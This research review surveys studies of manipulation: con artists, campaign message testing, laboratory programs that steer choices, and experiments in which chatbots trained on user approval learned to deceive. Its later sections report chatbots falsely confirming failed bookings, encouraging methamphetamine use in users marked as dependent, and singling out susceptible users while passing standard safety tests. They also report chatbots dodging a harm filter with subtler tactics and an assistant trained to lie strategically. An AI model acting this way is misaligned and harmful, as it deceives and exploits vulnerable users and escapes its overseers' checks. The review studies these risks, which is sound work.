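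In *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, Dolan (2025) reports that Turi, Visu-Petra and colleagues tried this game with 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison and 60 members of the public. The prisoners were worse at detecting lies overall, although we might expect them to do well if practice were the explanation. The more callous and deceitful the prisoners were, the worse they did. Among the public, good liars were somewhat better at detecting lies, but this was not true among the prisoners. Repeat offenders did slightly better than other prisoners, which gives the practice theory a little support.

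### Predicting which message will work

Campaign consultants also make a living by influencing strangers. They are expert persuaders rather than manipulators, but unlike most con artists, they will take part in research.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then compared the groups' opinions. Next, they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well each message had worked.

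Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how persuasive messages were in general, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Neither expertise in the issue nor long experience helped, although 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

All the messages came from advocacy groups, politicians and the like, who had presumably thrown out their worst ideas, so practitioners may be better than the public at writing messages or at telling a decent one from a hopeless one. But they seem unable to tell which of several decent messages is best, which a swindler would need to do to improve a script just by thinking about it.

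Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But everyone overestimated the effects, so the experts may have been more accurate partly because they expected smaller effects, as Broockman's practitioners did.

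General theories of persuasion have been little better than professional intuition at predicting which messages persuade people. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on over 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then rated the candidates or said how likely they were to vote for them. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that academics or campaigners considered important, such as attacks on the opponent, new facts, testimonials and appeals to anger. These features explained very little of the variation in effects, and some that predicted success in races below the presidency in 2018 did not in 2020.

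The researchers suggest that what persuades voters depends on what else they have heard. An advertisement about a candidate's experience might work very well until the opponent attacks that experience. Theories that ignore this context will be unreliable even if they describe something true about psychology.

Some advertisements were nevertheless more effective than others. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average advertisement had an effect of 1.2 percentage points immediately after viewing, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. An advertisement one standard deviation above average therefore had an effect of 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for one that was one standard deviation below. A campaign that could tell the two apart would get more than twice the effect from the same airtime by running the stronger one.

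Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns should test their advertisements, and their simulations suggest spending over 10% of the media budget on testing. Several of them have worked for Swayable, the company that ran the tests, but they analysed every experiment that met their criteria, so they could not select only the successful ones. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale, a campaign needs roughly 39,000 viewers per advertisement for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two advertisements. Tests in the 2020 races below the presidency averaged about 350 viewers per advertisement. A small test can still improve the odds of choosing well, but it captures only part of the possible gain.

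### Whether the tests miss face-to-face skill

One objection is that these tests could miss the practical skill of con artists because they ask for predictions or explanations. A campaigner has to predict how thousands of strangers will react, on average, to a paragraph of text, while a con artist deals with one person, watches their face and can change approach when something goes wrong. Paul Wilson didn't have to predict that the driver in Las Vegas would refuse to give up his keys. He only had to notice why the man was worried and answer him.

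Some of the evidence supports this reply. Wheeler's students judged the walkers without knowing how they did it, and Wright's good liars could also detect lies in person. Con artists also get better feedback than campaigners, because they see whether a mark hands over the money, while campaigners seldom learn which leaflet changed anybody's mind. According to Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, only 53% of Broockman's practitioners said they often used rigorous testing. Differences in the information practitioners had did not explain who predicted well, but few of them probably had feedback as quick as a con artist's.

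Still, manipulators' unspoken skill may not involve a better understanding of people. A con artist who has heard the same dozen objections hundreds of times may have a good answer to each without being better than average at working out what others are thinking. And if the only sign that manipulators understand people better is that they succeed, their success cannot also be evidence that this understanding causes it.

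None of these experiments compares practised swindlers with failed ones, and those on dark traits don't identify anyone who has succeeded at fraud. Wright's game comes closest, but lying about animal testing for half a minute is very different from keeping up a false identity for two months.

### Success without superior understanding

A scammer who contacts many people can rob more of them than one who is much better at spotting vulnerability. Suppose that 15% of people are particularly vulnerable to scams, the middle of the Exeter team's range, and that any scammer eventually gets money from one in 50 of these people and from nobody else. A scammer who messages 10,000 people at random reaches 1,500 vulnerable people and robs 30 of them. A second scammer identifies vulnerable people perfectly and approaches only them, but this takes so long that the scammer reaches just 500 and robs 10.

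The scammer with no insight need not waste much time on the other 8,500 people, because most of them will never reply. Those who reply have partly selected themselves, and routine questions like those used in the compounds will narrow the group further. The scammer then gets better at the conversation with practice, and a new worker in a compound benefits from other people's practice by using the script.

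Lack of scruple probably matters even more, because it determines who takes up fraud at all. Wright's participants felt more guilt and anxiety when they lied than when they told the truth, even though the experimenters had told them to lie and nobody's savings were at stake. Many perceptive people could presumably run a fake romance but would be ashamed to. Someone who isn't ashamed can make more attempts, carry on for longer and ask for larger sums, so they may well take more money than a better judge of character who stops at the first sign of distress.

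These explanations work less well for the largest frauds. A senior operator who has spent two months on one wealthy target can't make up for a mistake by sending more messages. Reading the victim well is plausibly part of the skill that syndicates look for at this stage. It may also be part of the skill of inventing a persona or script that hundreds of others use.

The claim that the most successful exploiters understand people best is therefore unproven. It is probably wrong about mass fraud, where average insight seems to be enough, but it may be right about a small number of people who close large deals or devise new methods. Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders have also found that the humans differed only slightly in ability, which leaves less variation for better understanding to explain.

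A program might therefore compete with mass fraudsters without rare insight, much as Hewitt's campaigns could find better advertisements by testing, without a theory of what to look for. The program would still need a way to turn feedback into better choices. Researchers have compared mathematical models with psychological principles for this purpose in laboratory tasks.

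## Laboratory tasks in which a program learns to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to steer people's choices without giving it any psychological principles. It learned first from records of ordinary play in simple games, then from long practice against a simulated player. When 157 people later played one of these games, 70% of their choices were for the button the program was promoting, although both buttons carried the same number of rewards.

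### From records of play to a steering program

The researchers began with data on people who played a game while nobody was trying to exploit them. They used the data to train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to predict each player's next choice. After every turn, the network updated a running summary of the game and converted it into a probability for each possible choice. The network was very small, with 3 to 10 units to hold the summary.

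The researchers then stopped adjusting the trained network and used it as a simulated player, against which they trained a second program by reinforcement learning. On each turn, this steering program decided what the simulated player would see or win, and it received a reward when the player did what the researchers wanted. It was trained to maximise its total reward over the whole game.

Training on the two-button game ran for up to 900,000 iterations, which would have taken far too long with real people. Simulated players also can't get suspicious and leave, whereas romance scammers have to practise on real targets and may lose one with each mistake.

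Finally, the researchers tried the steering program on new volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The volunteers now made the choices in place of the network, which only updated its summary after each one. The steering program used this summary to pick its next move, so it tailored its moves to each person based only on what they had just done in the game.

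### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

In the two-button game, participants chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the program set whether each square would pay. It could make both pay, or neither, and participants saw the result only for the square they chose.

The program's job was to get people to choose one of the squares, the target. The rules required exactly 25 rewards on each side, which kept the program from putting them all on the target. Any rewards it had not yet assigned had to fit into the remaining turns, so a side with ten rewards left and ten turns to go carried a reward on every one of those turns.

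The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 484 people. A new group of 157 participants then chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that would have resulted from choosing the two squares equally often.

The program did this by putting the other square's rewards where people were unlikely to see them. In simulations, it often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the program assigned rewards to the other square, which the player missed. It also began to reward only some target choices, which saved rewards for later without much effect on the player's preference. If the player started choosing the other square, the program briefly rewarded target choices more often.

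Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. The program put a reward on the other square right after each such visit, when the player was likely to have left.

Every smiley face in this game was genuine, and nobody lied to participants about where the rewards were. But someone who also saw all the missed rewards would have had no reason to prefer the target. The game is therefore a simple case of manipulation by selection, like telling a nervous flyer only about the planes that crashed.

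### When a hidden reward is cheapest

A simple simulated learner shows why timing matters. Suppose the learner gives each button a value, Q, which starts at 0. After choosing a button, it changes that button's value to Q + a(r − Q), where r is 1 if the button gave a reward and 0 if it didn't. The number a sets the learning speed, so with a = 0.5, the value moves halfway towards the latest result.

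The learner follows a logistic rule, choosing the target with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3D)). D is the target's value minus the other button's value, and 3 is the learner's sensitivity to that difference. At the start D is 0, so the probability is 50%. One reward on the target raises its value from 0 to 0.5 and the probability to about 82%. If the learner then chooses the target again and gets nothing, the value falls to 0.25 and the probability to about 68%.

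Suppose the program has to place a reward on the other button, which has never given one. If the learner chooses the target on that turn, it never finds out about the reward. If it chooses the other button, that button's value rises to 0.5 and the learner becomes less likely to choose the target next time. The program's expected loss is the chance that the learner finds the reward multiplied by that drop in likelihood.

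| Moment | Chance of choosing the target | Chance of finding the other reward | Chance of choosing the target after finding it | Expected cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | 50% | 50% | 18% | 15.9 |
| After one target reward and one miss | 68% | 32% | 32% | 11.5 |
| Straight after one target reward | 82% | 18% | 50% | 5.8 |
| After two target rewards in a row | 90% | 10% | 68% | 2.1 |

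A reward placed on the non-target option weakens the steering about seven times as much at the start as it does after two target rewards in a row. The best time to place it is when the learner is most committed to the target, because the learner probably won't find it then, and finding it would weaken the steering less.

This learner's chance of choosing the target also never drops below 50% until the other button pays, because that button's value stays at 0. Dezfouli and colleagues' program exploited this when they trained it on 1,000 simulated learners of the same general kind, called Q-learners. In the first half of the game, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other button none. Towards the end, it made the target pay more often and used up the other button's rewards. The Q-learners chose the target 73.4% of the time.

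People behave differently from Q-learners. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the program trained on human data against simulated Q-learners, the target's share of choices was only 55.2%. It was 58.1% when they ran the program trained on Q-learners against the simulated human. So the 70% result depended on a reasonably accurate model of people. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) also questions whether a handful of running values like Q can account for how people learn from rewards.

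The steering program had working skill without explicit understanding. The researchers had to run simulations afterwards to work out what its tactics were.

### Causing mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to make people commit more errors. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. Pressing was correct in 90% of the 350 trials, so it easily became automatic. The program could change only the order of the shapes.

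After the program had learned from 770 people, it was tested on 139 new participants, who made an average of 9.5 errors with a random order and 11.7 with the program's. That is 23% more errors, but only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

This version of the program received no information about how each participant was responding. Most participants became worse at holding back as the task went on, and the program exploited this weakness by putting more of the "do nothing" shapes near the end. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put people on their guard.

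The money-exchange game is closer to a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to send to the program, which played the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the total. It was trained on a simulated investor built from 232 people's responses to random repayments. Those people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

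When the researchers rewarded the program for its own earnings, it made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent only about a fifth of the money in the early rounds, the program sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment. With 209 new participants, the program earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

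Con men used much the same sequence when they let a mark win some money before taking a bigger stake. The strategy followed from the rules of the game and the way people respond to generosity, without anyone programming it into the trustee or giving the trustee stories about swindlers. However, a reasonably shrewd human player might well have done the same, and the researchers didn't test one as the trustee.

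Investors did not necessarily lose money to this program, because tripling the investment can leave both sides better off. In a second version, the researchers kept the same model of people and changed only the reward, now rewarding the program for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. With 155 participants, this version produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish version or the random trustee. If someone sent 10 units, for example, the trustee received 30 and returned about 30% of them, so each player ended the round with roughly 20.

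### Learning when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to teams whose members could talk to one another. Each of 25 teams had three university students and an AI assistant, and answered 25 trivia questions. After discussing a question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

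For the first ten questions, the assistant answered correctly 75% of the time. After that, for each question, a program decided whether the assistant should lie. When the assistant lied and the most accurate student so far had the wrong answer, it agreed with that student. The researchers wrote this tactic, and the program learned only when the assistant should lie.

The program needed a model of how trust changes, and the researchers tried two. In one, taken from psychological research, trust rose with each correct answer and fell with each mistake. The other was a neural network fitted to how teams had divided their points. Attacks using the neural network significantly reduced scores in a group of 13 teams. Scores also fell for the 12 teams attacked using the psychological model, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

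This result seems to favour data over psychology, though the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The two programs used different reward formulas, and one planned to the end of the game while the other planned only five rounds ahead. In a revised version of the paper, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) add that the psychological model predicted whom people would trust nearly as well as the other model.

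The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had made them lose points. They were slower to learn which of their teammates to believe. A swindler faces the same trade-off as this assistant, since each lie a victim discovers makes the next one less effective.

A program may also learn to influence people from records in which nobody does so successfully. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on recorded interactions between people who worked together poorly. By combining parts of different people's behaviour, the program learned to steer human partners towards better performance, including on new tasks. This influence was helpful, but the result suggests that removing examples of manipulation from the training data would not reliably prevent a program from learning to manipulate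 people.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

These experiments do not show whether an expert with a good psychological idea could do as well as a program trained on data. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a contest to test this, using the two-button game with 25 rewards on each side. The paper called the use of psychological principles "choice architecture" and the use of mathematical models "choice engineering".

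Researchers could enter either of two tracks. In the static track, they submitted a schedule that fixed in advance which buttons would give a reward on each of the 100 turns. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each participant's choices. The organisers planned to judge the tracks separately.

About 6 × 10^46 fixed schedules satisfy the rules, too many to test on people. A choice architect might reason that first impressions last and so put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other rewards at the end. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, this schedule gave the target 55% of a Q-learner's choices. A fixed schedule designed by computer for Q-learners reached 64%, and a program that also adapted to the learner reached 70%.

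The engineering approach did badly when it used the wrong model of the learner. The Q-learner chose the target only 53% of the time under the fixed schedule designed for CATIE, a different kind of simulated learner, and 52% under the adaptive one. In both cases the simple rule about first impressions did better.

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, assigning more participants to schedules that were doing well. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule, which used the CATIE model, significantly outperformed both Q-learning and intuition-based schedules. CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) combines several tendencies, such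 as repeating one's last choice and sometimes trying something else.

However, the highest-scoring entry in the competition began as a psychological hunch that people like finding a pattern and will stay with a button to follow it. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program, called RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick.

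RaCaS first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making the rewards more frequent again. If a participant tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned and committed to the target. The program mostly placed the other button's rewards on turns when the target was also about to reward a committed participant, and left any remaining ones until the end.

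The two versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2% (69.8% combined) and beat every other entry in both tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues estimate that one version was 3 to 8 percentage points ahead of the best fixed schedule and the other 2 to 7, which puts that schedule, presumably CATIE, at about 65%. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on psychological principles. One member reports in *Behind RaCaS* that the best of these scored roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule's score.

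| Entry | Starting point | Adapts to the participant? | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, first version | Attraction to patterns | Yes | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Attraction to patterns | Yes | 69.2% |
| Best fixed schedule, presumably CATIE | Mathematical model | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's best fixed schedule | Psychological principles | No | About 64% |

CATIE and RaCaS can both have won if Dan and colleagues' conclusion is about the static track, but the conclusion is then much narrower. Mathematical models may have produced the best fixed schedule, beating the RaCaS team's best attempt at one by about one point, but a psychological idea produced the best entry of any kind.

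RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedule doesn't show that psychology beats mathematics either, because RaCaS could respond to what participants did. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting to choices added six points even with the same underlying model, which is slightly more than that lead. A fairer comparison would be with the program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on human data, which was also adaptive. It scored 70% under the same rules, almost identical to RaCaS's result, though with different participants in a separate experiment.

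The contrast between psychology and mathematics is less clear than the competition's design suggests, because CATIE turns several psychological tendencies into numbers and RaCaS turns one into computer code. The RaCaS team got the idea when colleagues trying out the fixed schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic, and the team then refined the program in further trials. Political practitioners, who barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade, seldom get such quick feedback.

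It is also uncertain how much of RaCaS's success came from the pattern. The program also hid rewards, so participants who tried the other button often found nothing, and that button seemed to give less reward per click on average. They may have preferred the target because it seemed more rewarding. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of a predictable pattern from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A better test would use a program that hid rewards equally well but rewarded clicks on the target irregularly.

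The competition gives mixed evidence for the claim that successful exploiters understand people best. A good idea about people clearly helped the RaCaS team, but Dezfouli and colleagues did about as well with a program that wasn't based on one, using data on 484 people and a network with ten units.

### Predicting who is easy to steer

Some participants were much easier to steer than others. The size of the RaCaS effect implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in how often people chose the target, so some must have stayed close to 50%. It would help an exploiter to identify these people in advance.

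In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues tried to predict this from people's behaviour before any steering began. They fitted networks with only four units to people's choices in the two-button and press-or-wait tasks. For each kind of event, such as choosing a particular button and getting nothing, they calculated where a person's preference would settle if the event kept repeating.

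In the two-button task, steering moved one of these settling points from −0.24 to +1.11 in log odds, or from a 44% to a 75% chance of choosing one of the options. George and colleagues found this shift only for unrewarded choices; responses to rewards did not change significantly. This fits the tactic of leaving some target choices unrewarded, which works only if people tolerate the disappointment.

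The baseline settling point predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, accounting for about a third of the differences between people. George and colleagues classed 36% of participants as resistant. These people had shown almost no preference between the options at baseline.

The correlation may exaggerate how well a person's baseline predicts their susceptibility. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, people who start at one extreme have more room to move and will tend to drift back towards the average even without steering. The reported slope, −0.86, is close to the −1 expected if people's final preferences were unrelated to their starting ones. A more convincing test would measure the baseline, predict each person's behaviour under steering, and compare the results with an unsteered group.

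George and colleagues propose using their method to audit companies. An auditor would fit one of the small networks to records of users' behaviour and look for preferences that had moved outside the normal range. A company could use the same networks to decide which users to target, and it would have an advantage over an outside auditor because it already holds the records.

### How far the results generalise

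Participants in these tasks had little reason to resist. Among those who played against RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the others collected 24.6, so steering cost the second group about three cents each. Few people would think hard or ask a friend for advice over three cents. A scam victim stands to lose far more, and often has days to reconsider unless the scammer can create urgency.

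The program also controlled everything that mattered in the experiment for a hundred turns in a row, which is far more control than most attempts to influence people in ordinary life have. The effect of RaCaS was very large, at 1.16 standard deviations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. One review put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after allowing for unpublished studies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many nudges are single changes such as a new default, but they do show that a laboratory score is a poor guide to effects elsewhere.

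The steering program is also limited by how accurately its simulated player imitates people. Dezfouli and colleagues' program got the simulated player to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70%. They suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those who took the test. They also warn that a steering program can push the simulated player into situations that never arose in the original data, where the player's predictions may be poor. A game with two buttons has few such situations, but a conversation about money or grief could reach one within a few sentences.

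The tasks also provide unusually clear feedback. The program immediately receives a record of which button a person chose, and Musaffar and colleagues' assistant required data on who was right on every question. The researchers point out that real decisions often have delayed or ambiguous results. A romance scammer may wait two months to learn whether the approach worked, although replies along the way offer some guidance.

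In other respects, the experiments may understate what a program could do. The rule about equal rewards handicapped it severely, and casinos and shopping apps don't have to follow such a rule. The researchers had data on a few hundred people, while a large platform has data on millions. Simulations of people are also improving. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, describes Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. Centaur predicts human choices in any task that can be put into words, and it outperformed specialised psychological models, even on some tasks it had not been trained on. Someone with a model like that might not need to collect new data for each way of steering people. But predicting choices is only the first step in Dezfouli and colleagues' method, and a simulation that predicts them well may still be too inaccurate for a program to practise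 on.

These tasks are good evidence that people's choices have regularities that a program can find and use without any psychological theory. They are much weaker evidence on whether programs do this better than skilled manipulators, because none of the experiments included one. The closest comparison was between RaCaS, which was based on human insight, and Dezfouli and colleagues' program, which used machine learning. The two performed almost equally well, and RaCaS also needed a computer to run it.

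The steering program in the two-button game had only four possible moves on each turn, since each button could either give a reward or not. A chatbot can write almost anything, so it has far more ways to influence someone, but the effective ones are harder to find by trial and error. Researchers have studied whether chatbots still find them when they are rewarded in training for users' approval.

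## Training experiments that reward a chatbot for users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a chatbot for pleasing simulated users. Nobody told it to manipulate them, but it learned to encourage users' addictions and to lie about failed bookings.

The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Companies have good reasons to train such models further on users' approval. A thumbs-up is free to collect, unlike ratings from expensive paid raters, and satisfied users are more likely to come back. Some companion apps already train on engagement.

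### What the chatbot learned in four settings

Another language model wrote about 130,000 situations in which someone might turn to the chatbot. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. The chatbot could discover a manipulative tactic only by producing a hint of it by chance and getting a good rating.

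In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy conversations, users had a problem such as gambling or violence and wanted the chatbot to approve of it. The chatbot learned to approve of the behaviour and sometimes to help with it. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicines from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

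Other users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

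In the advice setting, users were undecided about trying something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to keep turning out well. In the political setting, the chatbot often agreed with users before training and learned to agree even with extreme views.

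These changes took only a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became more harmful. Some of the behaviour carried over to situations the chatbot had not been trained on, and one version trained only on giving advice also lied about bookings.

### Picking out the 2%

A chatbot trained only with users who reward encouragement will presumably learn to encourage them, so Williams and colleagues' more important experiment is the one that mixed two kinds of user. In its therapy conversations, just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sensible advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

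For example, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently scores higher than using either policy for everyone, but it raises the average by only 0.1 points over giving everyone honest advice. A company watching the average would barely notice. However, the chatbot learns from individual conversations, and it gains five points in each one with a susceptible user.

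In a blog post with the same title, the team argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris even though Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. Similarly, 2% of a million conversations would give a chatbot 20,000 examples to learn from.

An average safety score can easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, a chatbot that encourages harm in all of those and in no others still behaves well 98% of the time. Standard tests may detect even less, because their questions don't include notes about a dependent user. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language, and the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

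The researchers worried that the word "gullible" made susceptible users too easy to recognise, so they tried other cues, this time with half the users susceptible. When they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot had difficulty recognising susceptible users after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

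In another version, susceptible users differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue. The chatbot learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use gullibility. It therefore needed only a trait that went with good ratings for bad advice, and did not have to understand why anyone was susceptible.

Romance scammers also sort people, but they lose little by messaging the wrong person. In the example above, a chatbot that encourages the wrong person loses six points, so it gains more than a scammer does from identifying susceptible users accurately. The chatbot also gives everyone else good advice, whereas a scammer drops them, so a susceptible user who asked friends about the chatbot would probably hear that it was sensible.

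### Remedies that led to subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot did score better on the tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company using this remedy might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this tactic even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. The tactic is harder to recognise than a false confirmation because a question about the weather in New York looks like ordinary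 advice unless the reader asks why the chatbot brought it up.

The filter caught most of the harmful therapy replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The blog post suggests it extrapolated from milder ones. Suppose a reply that sympathises with a gambler's urge gets a 6, and one that calls an occasional bet understandable gets a 7. Both pass the filter, so the chatbot learns to express stronger approval. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost all the therapy conversations. A company could prevent much of this harm by keeping the filter on after release, but that would not help with bookings, where the filter didn't detect the problem.

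Another remedy is to collect the ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, with a language model supplying the ratings. They scored a shopper's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. When the language model rated the chatbots straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, when neither did.

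Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Chatbots trained this way were more truthful, and real benefit rose along with satisfaction. The method also did better in a study with human participants. It should work best when harm appears quickly and the simulation includes it. A shopper soon discovers that a television isn't 8K, but a smoker who wanted encouragement to keep smoking may be glad of it for years before the harm appears.

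### How the chatbot's reasoning justified its advice

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. One simulated user, a restaurant owner called Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through his shifts. When the notes about Pedro described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot wrote that a relapse would hurt him and advised him not to take the drug. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job and told him to take it.

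In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its replies as being for the user's own good. In an extreme test, according to the notes on another user, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The chatbot wrote that the doctors were wrong, and only one of 20 replies advised against the drug. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities. The training had included no written reasoning, so these justifications were a side effect of rewarding the replies.

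Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found a similar effect with other habits, such as choosing an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. After rewarding a model for one choice, they instructed it to follow principles that favoured the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and twisted them more to justify the choice it had learned.

Other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so the chatbot's reasoning is not reliable evidence of bad or good intentions. Williams and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to keep asking why it had its goals, which may have produced talk of motives that did not affect its reply.

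The training changed which replies the chatbot was likely to give to which users, and this did not require the chatbot to have anything like an intention. Like the program that kept sad stories at the top of a widowed user's feed, the chatbot exploited people because doing so raised its score.

### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues invented both the susceptible users and the clues that identified them. They also told the rating model what these users wanted. In the overspending conversations, the users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore can't show how common such people are.

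The researchers reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which they find easy to believe. Some people like to hear that they are right, many rate a reply before they know its consequences, and nobody sees everything a chatbot does. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

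This is a good reason to think that susceptible users exist, but a chatbot also has to recognise them. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement gains five points if the user is susceptible and loses six if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a cue must be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. If half are susceptible, as in the tests with weaker cues, it need only be 1.2 times as common. Companies may hold enough data on their users to find very strong cues, but in the 2% experiment the chatbot was given one.

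The experiments may understate the danger because they could not test manipulation that takes longer to work. Conversations were only one or two exchanges long, since training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten.

Some real users seem to reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation could distort their beliefs or values, or when Claude made personal decisions for them. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. This supports Liang and colleagues' idea of asking for ratings later. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and we can't know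 what the same people would have thought of a more careful reply.

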